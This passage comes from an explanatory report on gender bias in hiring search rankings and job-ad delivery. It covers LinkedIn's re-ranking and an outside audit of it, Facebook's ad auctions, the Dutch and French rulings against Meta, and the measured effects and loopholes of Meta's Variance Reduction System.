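| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2.637 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.636 |

Requiring a minimum share of women in each part of the list closes only half of the gap in exposure. The rule doesn't set the order within each part, and the first few places get much of the exposure. It is still fast and easy to explain, and it gives every recruiter the same list.

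### What happened at LinkedIn

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on its Recruiter product, which companies use to search for candidates. A randomly chosen half of several hundred thousand users saw re-ranked results. The target for each gender was its share of all candidates who matched the search.

The proportion of searches that met the minimum at every depth rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the top 100 results, the more under-represented gender's share rose, on average, from about 77 to about 99 percent of its target. (Geyik and colleagues report the logarithms of these ratios, −0.259 and −0.011.) Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all Recruiter users.

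The improvement in representation is unsurprising, since the algorithm enforces what the test measured. Recruiters apparently found the candidates just as good, which is a more useful result, but the reported results do not include how many women were hired. The target also treats everyone who matches a search as qualified. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken service, women who took time off drop out of the results before LinkedIn calculates the target, and the re-ranker can't add them back.

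The best recent evidence comes from *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, without LinkedIn's knowledge. For searches based on real job postings, they compared women's share of the top results with their share of the whole list. Women were under-represented in the top 25 in nearly every search. The gap had almost disappeared by ranks 75 to 100, but many recruiters never look that far.

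LinkedIn may still use DetGreedy despite this. The algorithm allows a shortfall of just under one person at any depth, which is almost 10 percentage points in a top 10, 4 in a top 25 and 1 in a top 100. If men tend to have slightly higher scores, DetGreedy would produce a gap that is widest at the top and then shrinks, although the real gaps may be larger than it allows.

The audit also had limited access because Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides candidates outside the user's extended network. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels in 95 percent of the cases they checked. They warn that LinkedIn's published descriptions of its system are several years old and that the system may have changed.

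*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's broader approach. According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn now looks for fixes that don't need demographic data and uses such data cautiously where it can justify doing so. LinkedIn also says it notifies recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results, but the auditors never saw such a notice.

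Measuring exposure only once would miss two problems. First, a candidate's chances depend on staying in the results from one day to the next. Behzad and colleagues repeated searches over five days and found that this stability differed between women and men. Second, rules that equalise exposure can look fair overall but leave minority groups further behind over time, as happened in simulations they review of a system that recommends new connections.

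### When gender labels are missing or wrong

Re-ranking by gender requires knowing each candidate's gender, which LinkedIn's system inferred. Suppose a site guesses gender from names, and 40 percent of the people it labels as women are men, while 10 percent of those it labels as men are women. A top 10 that appears balanced, with five people of each label, would contain only 3.5 women on average (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1).

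Re-ranking can even reduce the number of women in the top results when gender labels are inaccurate. For example, a top 10 sorted by relevance might contain six people labelled as women, but four actual women on average. Allowing at most five people with each label would lower that average to 3.5.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested the same error rates, 40 and 10 percent, on artificial data. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal representation throughout the list. Sorting with no fairness rule scored about 0.75. Three standard fair-ranking methods, including DetGreedy and the method of Singh and Joachims, scored 0.68 or less under a strict version of the fairness rule.

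Their own method scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98 percent of the best possible utility. It uses the probability that each person is a woman to limit the expected number of people from each group in every top k. The limits allow some slack, which matters less further down the list. In the example above, the top 10 would need eight people labelled as women to include five actual women on average, since 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.

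This calculation requires good estimates of the error rates, and the method's guarantees assume that errors about different people are independent. The older methods did better on real data. When Mehrotra and Vishnoi ranked chess players using gender and race inferred from names, every fair-ranking method did better than having no rule, although theirs did best. But *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) tested another of LinkedIn's published algorithms with five ways of inferring demographics and found that the harm was hard to predict. In some cases, groups became disadvantaged only after the "fair" re-ranking.

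### Rankings made by language models

Newer search tools often rank candidates with embedding models, language models that turn text into numbers so that software can measure how closely a profile matches a job. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models for Malt, a freelancing platform. They generated 4,019 artificial profiles and gave 669 of them a twin that differed only in wording that marks gender, such as pronouns and job titles. They then ranked both versions of each of these profiles separately against the same competitors.

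In English and Dutch, the change moved candidates by less than one place on average. In French, Spanish and German, where many job titles and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, it could move them by hundreds of places. The largest average shift was 525 places, for the model E5 base in French, almost always in favour of the masculine version. Most of these shifts happened far below the results a recruiter would read, but the top 10 changed too. When at least one twin reached the top 10, both did so only 20 percent of the time.

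Accuracy and fairness didn't always conflict: Arctic Embed v2, the most accurate model at matching profiles to project descriptions, showed little overall preference for either gender. But it still moved French, Spanish and German candidates by more than 110 places on average, so individual women and men could gain or lose a lot from grammar alone. The test also left out names and career gaps, so the good results in English don't show that these models treat women and men alike.

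Engineers can try to remove gender from the scores themselves. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) uses a language model that represents each word as a mixture of separate senses. Its method changes the weights of those senses while the model scores documents, so engineers can adjust the correction without retraining.

Ranking also matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A document that ranks too low can't influence the answer. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) compared several ways of ranking these documents. Rankers that adjusted for exposure brought the protected group closer to an equal share than rankers that considered only usefulness. Randomising the order of equally relevant documents was less effective, because the relevance scores were already biased.

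## Why do job ads reach men and women unequally when the advertiser asks for everyone?

Job ads affect who hears about a job, before any ranking affects which candidates the employer sees. An employer can ask Facebook to show an ad to all adults in a region, but its budget rarely covers everyone, so Facebook's owner, Meta, decides which of them see it. If women make up a smaller share of the people who see the ad than of the people eligible to see it, the ad has a delivery skew.

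### How the auction works

Whenever a user's screen has room for an ad, Meta's software holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote the company's explanation that the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate, and the ad's quality and relevance. In its simplest form:

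total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The action is what the advertiser wants people to do, such as click. If an employer bids 10 per click and the system predicts that 2 percent of men will click, showing the ad to a man is worth 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, plus the quality score. The formula has no term for gender, but the auction can still exclude women in two ways.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
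| **Women click less** | | |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 1.5% |
| Value of the job ad (bid 10, quality 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Value of the best rival ad | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Who wins | Job ad | Rival |
| **Rivals pay more for women** | | |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 2.1% |
| Value of the job ad (bid 10, quality 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Value of the best rival ad | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Who wins | Job ad | Rival |

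In the first case, women are three quarters as likely as men to click, but none of them sees the ad. In the second, women are slightly more likely than men to click, but again none of them sees the ad, because a company selling something else will pay more to show them its own. Raising the bid by 5 percent, to 10.5, would reach the women in the second case.

Predicted click rates vary from person to person, so audiences are usually mixed. Suppose the click rates in the first case are averages, and individual predictions follow a bell curve around them with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. To beat a rival worth 0.22, the job ad needs a predicted click rate above 1.7 percent. About 73 percent of men and 34 percent of women exceed that rate, so if equal numbers are online, men make up 68 percent of the audience. If the best rival is worth 0.30, the ad needs a rate above 2.5 percent,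 and men make up 87 percent. The same modest difference in averages produces a larger skew when the ad can win only the users with the highest predicted click rates.

### An ad for science careers

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found a skew that looked like the second case. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its Facebook ad, a picture with the words "Information about STEM careers", ran in 191 countries. In each country, the website asked for both men and women aged 18 and over and offered the same maximum price per click for both. The maximum started at $0.20, and the website raised it in 29 mostly wealthy countries where the ad was reaching too few people.

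Men saw the ad about 2.5 million times and women about 2 million times.

| Age | Times men saw the ad | Times women saw the ad | Men's excess | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
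| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

In every age group, women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it. Women seemed to use Facebook more than men did, according to industry figures, so there was no shortage of women to show the ad to. Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the system had learned local prejudices about women's work. They compared countries using World Bank data on women's employment, girls' schooling and legal equality, but none of these measures was significantly related to the skew.

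The remaining explanation was that ads cost more to show to women. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men, compared with an overall average of 45 cents. The estimated premium was about 13 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at ages 35 to 44. This may be because women's clicks are worth more to advertisers. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping baskets.

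Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not see rival bids or how the auction worked. The skew also does not track price closely. At ages 45 to 54, the estimated premium for women was only about 3 cents, yet men saw the ad 37 percent more often. The website paid the same average price for women's and men's clicks, about 12 cents. That does not refute the price explanation, because an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid loses the expensive auctions and pays nothing for them.

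The click rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they describe only the women the system chose to show the ad to. In the bell-curve example, suppose rival ads are worth 0.27 for women and 0.22 for men. The job ad then reaches only women with predicted click rates above 2.2 percent. If the predictions are accurate, these women click 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for the men who see the ad. An observer would conclude that women were keener on the job, although women overall were less likely to click. Women's higher click rates therefore fit the price explanation well, but they don't rule out that the system also expected less interest from women.

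Smaller tests in the United States produced skews on other platforms. Women received 41 percent of the views for which Google's display network reported a gender, 44 percent on Twitter and 14 percent on Instagram. Instagram was the only one of these where men were known to click more, at about twice the women's rate, so predicted interest may have added to the effect of price there. (Twitter did not report click rates by gender.)

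An advertiser could in principle correct the skew by running separate campaigns for women and men, each with its own budget. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ads because it did not allow employment ads to exclude either gender. The rule, which keeps employers from hiding jobs from women, also keeps them from paying extra to reach women.

### Separating price from prediction

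Ali and colleagues tested the effect of budget by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people who saw it at the smallest budgets and less than 45 percent at the largest. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since an advertiser with little money will lose more of the auctions for sought-after users. A small employer may therefore reach proportionally fewer women than a large one with an identical ad.

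The researchers then held the budget constant and changed the content. An ad for a bodybuilding website reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and an ad for a cosmetics page reached an audience more than 90 percent female. The picture caused nearly all of the difference. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

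That speed suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures directly, not relying on who clicked. To check, Ali and colleagues took five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98 percent transparent. Users saw only a white square, but software could still analyse the image data. Among all US users, ads with the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58 percent male, compared with 44 percent for the feminine pictures. The transparent copies had the same skew as the originals, within statistical error. Since people could not tell the white squares apart, the difference must have come from the platform's own prediction and not from users' reactions.

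Finally, the researchers advertised real vacancies. They wrote ads for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and linked them to listings on a job site. All the ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber industry jobs was 90 percent male and the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female. Price cannot explain why these ads reached such different audiences, though it can explain why a single ad reaches more men than women.

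Ali and colleagues tested particular ads and do not claim that every lumberjack ad would reach the same audience. They also don't show that the software's predictions were wrong, since men may click on lumber ads more often. But their results show that limits on targeting are not enough to make delivery equal. In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop US advertisers from targeting job ads by gender, and none of the ads in these tests targeted by gender. If employers respond to such limits by choosing broader audiences, the platform's choices about who sees each ad will matter even more.

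### Do the skews reflect qualifications?

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified to fell trees, so a system that looks for qualified applicants will find more men. This matters in US law, which lets employers advertise on the basis of genuine job requirements.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) controlled for differences in qualifications by choosing pairs of vacancies with similar requirements, at employers or in industries with different proportions of women.

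| Job | Employer expected to attract men | Employer expected to attract women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of these jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% at jewellery shops) |

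Both ads in a pair ran at the same time and for the same audience. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is about equally qualified to deliver groceries, so if qualifications alone determined who saw the ads, the two should have reached similar proportions of women. The researchers repeated each comparison three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

On Facebook, the gap was statistically significant in all nine trials, and the ad for the employer with more women always reached a higher proportion of women. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this pattern. On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials was significant, and only barely. If nine independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 37 percent, so the LinkedIn result is weak evidence of a gap.

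The LinkedIn tests could have missed a moderate skew. LinkedIn does not report the gender of the people who see an ad, so Imana and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, then inferred gender from the location of each view. LinkedIn withholds the location when a county has too few views, which left between 31 and 44 percent of views unclassified in one set of trials. In one comparison, women accounted for 54 percent of the classified views of the Instacart ad and 49 percent for Domino's. This difference was not significant, because with about 900 classified views a gap had to reach about 6.5 points. But the jewellery and car dealership ads in the same set of trials differed by 6 points in the opposite direction from the one expected, so the LinkedIn results showed no consistent pattern.

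The paired design rules out differences in qualifications as the explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may prefer working for Instacart to working for Domino's, and Facebook's system may have learned this from their behaviour. The researchers argue that US law may not accept this justification, because a preference in the data is not a requirement of the job.

The researchers also tested whether the employer's choice of objective was causing the skew. In the main trials, they had used the "conversion" objective, under which Facebook looks for people likely to act on an ad. They ran the Facebook ads again with the "reach" objective, under which Facebook shows the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three trials for each kind of job still showed a significant skew. An employer who gives up the search for likely applicants and chooses "reach"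 can therefore reduce the skew but not eliminate it.

Facebook argued in earlier litigation that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for deciding where and how to publish their ads. That is harder to defend when an employer asks for the widest possible audience, selects no gender, and still gets a skewed audience.

### The case for relevance

Platforms defend their systems by arguing that relevant ads benefit everyone, because users see fewer ads that bore them and advertisers get more responses. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness, a campaign group that tested the company's job ads, that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". Facebook also told advertisers that an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver.

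The first auction example shows this benefit. Showing the job ad to 1,000 men produces 20 clicks on average, while showing it to 500 men and 500 women produces 17.5, so the employer loses an eighth of its clicks by splitting the audience equally. For most products, few people would want to give up those clicks for the sake of balance. Ali and colleagues distinguish the skew in cosmetics ads, which may reinforce stereotypes but is unlikely to break the law, from the skew in job ads.

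Yet the difference in relevance does not justify showing the ad only to men. If equal numbers of women and men are online, women are 43 percent of the people who would click (1.5 out of every 3.5) but none of the people who see the ad. A platform that delivered ads in proportion to interest would show this ad to many women. As in the ranking of the six software engineers, a small difference in relevance produces a large difference in exposure.

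In the second auction example, women are more interested in the job than men are, but they see a different ad because a rival advertiser pays more. Relevance to users therefore doesn't explain the gap. A platform can defend this result as an efficient way to sell advertising space, but not as a service to women looking for work.

A click is also only a proxy for what employers want, which is good applicants. Women may click less often on an ad for lumber jobs, but those who do click could be just as suitable as the men. Ali and colleagues add that mistakes are hard for users to notice. Anyone can buy a magazine aimed at the other gender to see its ads, but a Facebook user has no easy way to find out which job ads the system didn't show them.

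### The Dutch and French decisions

European complaints about these practices relied on tests by Global Witness. In 2022 and 2023, the organisation paid to run Facebook ads for real vacancies from the job site Indeed in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa. The ads used gender-neutral wording and pictures. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

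Global Witness and two women's rights groups, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and Fondation des Femmes in France, then filed complaints with the equality and data protection authorities of both countries.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17, that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated the display of job ads as a service, which brought it under Dutch equal treatment law. It accepted that the Global Witness research created a presumption of discrimination.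 This shifted the burden of proof to Meta, which failed to rebut the presumption. Meta also had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and had not shown that it did so.

The Global Witness tests are weaker evidence about causes than the paired ads, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications. The complainants didn't have to establish the cause. Once they had shown a large enough disparity, Meta had to explain it, and only Meta had access to the data and the algorithm. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that, according to the Institute, Meta had acknowledged that gender could be part of the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping.

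The Dutch decision is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider its findings if the case went further. A Dutch lawyer said the decision could lead to fines or orders from the data protection regulator. Meta declined to comment on the ruling. In 2023 it said that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, which is true, but the complaint was about delivery. Meta had by then changed its delivery algorithm for job ads in the United States, where it uses a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Global Witness called it "outrageous" that the company had not done the same elsewhere.

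France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the body recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory, and that Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

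A year later, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann discussed the cases in a Turkish-language interview, Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). She called the Dutch decision a precedent and said it was the first time a big technology company had been held to account under a European country's equal treatment law. The Institute had not found age discrimination, although the tests also showed differences between age groups. Meta had argued in the Dutch proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The French body had given Meta three months to fix the problem, and that period ended in early 2026. Bannor did not mention a fine, a court judgment or a change to the algorithm in either country, though that is weak evidence that none had occurred.

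## Did changing the ad system reduce the gender skew?

Meta changed its ad system to correct skewed delivery after a lawsuit over housing ads. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race to choose who would see housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in ad delivery, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. That system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), gave the ad auction the additional goal of making the people who see an ad resemble the people who could have seen it.

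### What the system measures

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the settlement compares that audience with the one the ad actually reaches. For women, the two ratios are:

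eligible ratio = (women's views of all ads in the past 30 days)/(the whole eligible audience's views of all ads in the past 30 days)

delivery ratio = (women's views of this ad)/(everyone's views of this ad)

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ · (|eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for women + |eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for men)

Suppose the eligible ratios for men and women are 50 percent each, but men get 40 percent of the ad's views and women get 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. With two genders, this variance is the gap between women's share of the views and their eligible ratio, not the variance used in statistics. The calculation leaves out views by people whose gender Meta doesn't know.

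If the target is an even split, Lambrecht and Tucker's ad for science careers, which got 56 percent of its views from men, had a variance of 0.06, and the most skewed lumber ads in the tests by Ali and colleagues had a variance of 0.4. The target isn't always an even split, though, because the eligible ratio counts views, not people. If women spent more time on Facebook and received 54 percent of all ad views, the variance of the science ad would rise to 0.1.

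The measure is a form of demographic parity and does not account for who is interested in an ad or qualified for what it offers.

### How the system changes bids

While an ad is running, VRS repeatedly measures its variance and adjusts its bids with a multiplier:

total value = bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality

In the earlier auction where women clicked less, the job ad was worth 0.20 for women and lost to a rival worth 0.22. A multiplier of 1.14 would raise its value just enough to win. If some women already see an ad, the system can also raise women's share of the views by bidding less for men, without showing the ad to any more women.

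A machine learning model raises or lowers each bid. Its inputs are the latest variance measurement, with random noise added for privacy, and a numerical summary of the person about to see the ad. The model doesn't receive anyone's gender or race, but the summary must contain clues to gender, or the model would have no basis for selecting which bids to raise. Advertisers don't learn what multiplier the model applied to their bids or how it affected their costs.

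The settlement doesn't require every ad to be balanced. In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each variance limit. The Justice Department gave the end of that year as the deadline for the main targets. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the settlement's outside reviewer, covers May to August 2024. Its results for gender were:

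| Housing ads with | Variance limit | Required share of ads | Share that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 views | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 views | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| More than 1,000 views | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 views | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse got the same percentages as Meta, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It tested Meta's method on artificial data and did not run any ads. Imana and colleagues also note that Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Without comparable figures from before the change, the table can't show how much the system improved delivery.

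Meta later extended VRS voluntarily. In October, Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that VRS now covered US job and credit ads and would cover housing and job ads in Canada by the end of the month.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the effect of VRS by running the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They turned VRS on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Real housing ads must carry that label and so can't run without VRS, so the researchers used ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 views on average.

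The researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of 30,000 people each, balanced by race and gender. They showed the two copies of each ad to different audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. The copies could still face different competition from other advertisers, so the researchers repeated each comparison on three sets of audiences. Six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions made 36 pairs, half for measuring gender and half for measuring race.

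VRS clearly reduced the variance for race. Without VRS, the variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15.

There was much less gender skew to correct. Without VRS, the variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs, and VRS reduced it further in only some cases. That is 83 percent of the pairs, close to the 84.5 percent that the settlement requires of housing ads with more than 1,000 views, so ads like these would nearly have met the gender target without correction. None of them was a job ad, and the test can't show how well VRS would correct a skew as large as the one for lumber jobs.

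Meta's eligible ratios aren't public, so the researchers estimated them using the average delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS, 45 percent men and 55 percent women. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that VRS works. However, the estimate closely matched the make-up of the audiences after Meta had linked the voter records to accounts, which is good independent support for it.

Across all 36 pairs, turning on VRS reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by an average of 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 percent. In all three gender comparisons for the hair product, fewer women and fewer men saw the ad when VRS was on.

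The evidence on job ads is more discouraging, though it comes from a single ad and concerns race. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad, declaring it as an employment or credit ad.

| How they declared the ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at 42 percent. The housing version came close to that, but the employment and credit versions stayed more than 10 percentage points away. The settlement sets no targets for job ads, so Meta was free to apply a weaker correction to them. The researchers did not repeat this test for gender, so the effect of VRS on the gender skew in job ads remains unmeasured.

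### What the settlement's metric allows

A system can meet the targets without giving women more opportunities. Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women have equal numbers of views, so the variance from an even baseline is zero, although 100 times as many men as women know about the offer. The researchers recommend counting people instead of views.

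The targets also count every ad equally, however many views it gets, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest ones alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data. The main target for race allows 19 percent of ads to exceed the limit. If these were the largest ads, they would account for 79 percent of all views, compared with about 19 percent if they were chosen at random. The allowance for gender is smaller, and there is no evidence that Meta favoured large advertisers in this way, but the published targets wouldn't reveal it if it had. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would close this loophole.

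The targets also don't limit how skewed the exempt ads can be. A housing ad with a variance of 0.4 counts as one miss, the same as an ad with a variance of 0.11.

Finally, the system can improve the metric by showing an ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group instead of more people in the other. If 600 men and 400 women see an ad, and half of the eligible audience are women, showing it to 200 fewer men brings the variance to zero without reaching any more women. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad's total views not fall. They also suggest that Meta share the burden of the correction, which currently falls on advertisers and on the people who no longer see their ads.

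### Splitting the budget

The higher cost may come from how Meta built the system rather than from the goal itself. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

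An employer in the United States can't use this method on Facebook, because Meta doesn't let job advertisers target by gender. Meta could split the budget on an employer's behalf, using the gender users report and the race estimates it already makes for VRS. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta already offers tools that automatically split advertisers' budgets for other purposes.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, however. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found this in a real campaign on Google Search. They worked with a US state agency advertising a website with advice and grants for people starting businesses. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach women and men equally. The agency could lawfully target by gender because the ads were for a public service, not for jobs, housing or credit.

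### Clicks or conversions

The agency's contractor had been running two campaigns with the same wording, search terms and average daily budget of $65. For one, it set Google to maximise clicks on the ad. For the other, it set Google to maximise conversions. A conversion here meant a second click, on particular links within the website, which was treated as a sign that the visitor was using the site.

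Over 31 weeks in 2024, the campaign that maximised clicks was consistently shown more often to men, who accounted for 55.0 percent of views by people whose gender Google had inferred. In the campaign that maximised conversions, men's share was 48.6 percent overall and fluctuated from week to week without a consistent skew.

A likely reason is that men who saw the ad were more likely to click on it, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website. A system that maximises clicks can therefore get more of them by showing the ad to men. Corpus and Koenecke couldn't see inside Google's auction, so they offer this only as a hypothesis. But the campaigns had the same settings apart from the bidding objective, so the difference in results is good evidence that the objective affected who saw the ad. Conversions were also closer to the agency's real goal, which was for people to use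 its website. In this case, the better target came with a smaller gender gap and needed no fairness term, but women won't always have the higher conversion rate.

### What the split achieved on Google

Google labels users as male, female or unknown. Advertisers can target men or women, but they can't target the unknown group by itself. Separate campaigns for men and women would therefore miss everyone labeled unknown. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out would be a bad way to advertise a public service.

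To solve this, the researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns. Each pair had one campaign for women and one for men. One pair included users of unknown gender with the men, and the other included them with the women. The researchers split the budget equally between the campaigns for each gender. The experiment lasted six weeks in early 2025, and they varied the days and times at which each pair ran.

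| Men's share of views by people with a known gender | Maximising clicks | Maximising conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

When the aim was clicks, including unknown users almost eliminated the benefit. Men's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's size, that would mean about 400 more views by women, compared with over 4,000 for the campaigns that targeted one gender. The agency couldn't control how each mixed campaign divided its money between unknown users and the gender it targeted.

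The single-gender campaigns had a different problem, because equal spending did not produce equal views. When the aim was clicks, the campaigns split spending almost exactly in half, but men received 52.2 percent of the views. This implies that a woman's view cost about 10 percent more than a man's. If those prices had stayed the same, the agency would have had to spend about 52 percent of the budget on women to get equal views. When the aim was conversions, an equal budget turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men. Anyone who splits a budget therefore needs to keep checking the results and moving money between the groups.

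Splitting also raised costs. The single-gender campaigns cost the most per thousand views, the original campaigns cost the least, and those that included unknown users were in between. This doesn't contradict Imana and colleagues, who compared budget splitting with Meta's VRS rather than with an ordinary campaign. Together, the two studies suggest that splitting costs more than an ordinary campaign but may cost less than VRS.

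The Google results come from one agency's campaigns, and the split ran at a different time of year from the original, so seasonal changes could have affected the comparison. The true gender of the unknown users is also uncertain. When Corpus and Koenecke simulated these users' gender, the estimated skew changed little under most assumptions, but the skew towards men grew when they assumed that 58 percent were men.

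They also warn that the $2-per-click cap on bids by non-profit organisations, which get free advertising from Google, will exclude more women than men if women's clicks cost more. A fixed maximum bid may have had a similar effect on the science careers ad.

### After court oversight

Court oversight of Meta's system was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the system is still running. Corpus and Koenecke presented their paper that same week and described VRS as in use, but Meta last updated its public announcement in December 2023 and the Justice Department its case page in January 2025. The end of oversight makes little legal difference for job ads, because the settlement never covered them and Meta could have withdrawn the correction at any time.

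There is no sign that Meta has introduced anything similar in Europe. Austin names only the United States and Canada as places where VRS would operate. For "certain European countries", the announcement mentions only limits on targeting by age, gender and postcode, not a correction to delivery. According to the Reuters story on LexisNexis, when Meta rejected the French equality body's ruling, a spokesperson said the company was "assessing" its options.

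Meta has the data it would need to correct for gender in Europe. It estimates race from US census statistics about surnames and neighbourhoods, but for gender it uses what users report about themselves. The correction would have to be large, though. In the Global Witness tests, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for ads for typically male jobs. Compared with an evenly split eligible audience, that is a variance of about 0.41, four times the looser of the two limits in the US settlement.

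## Does gender bias enter objectives learned from human preferences?

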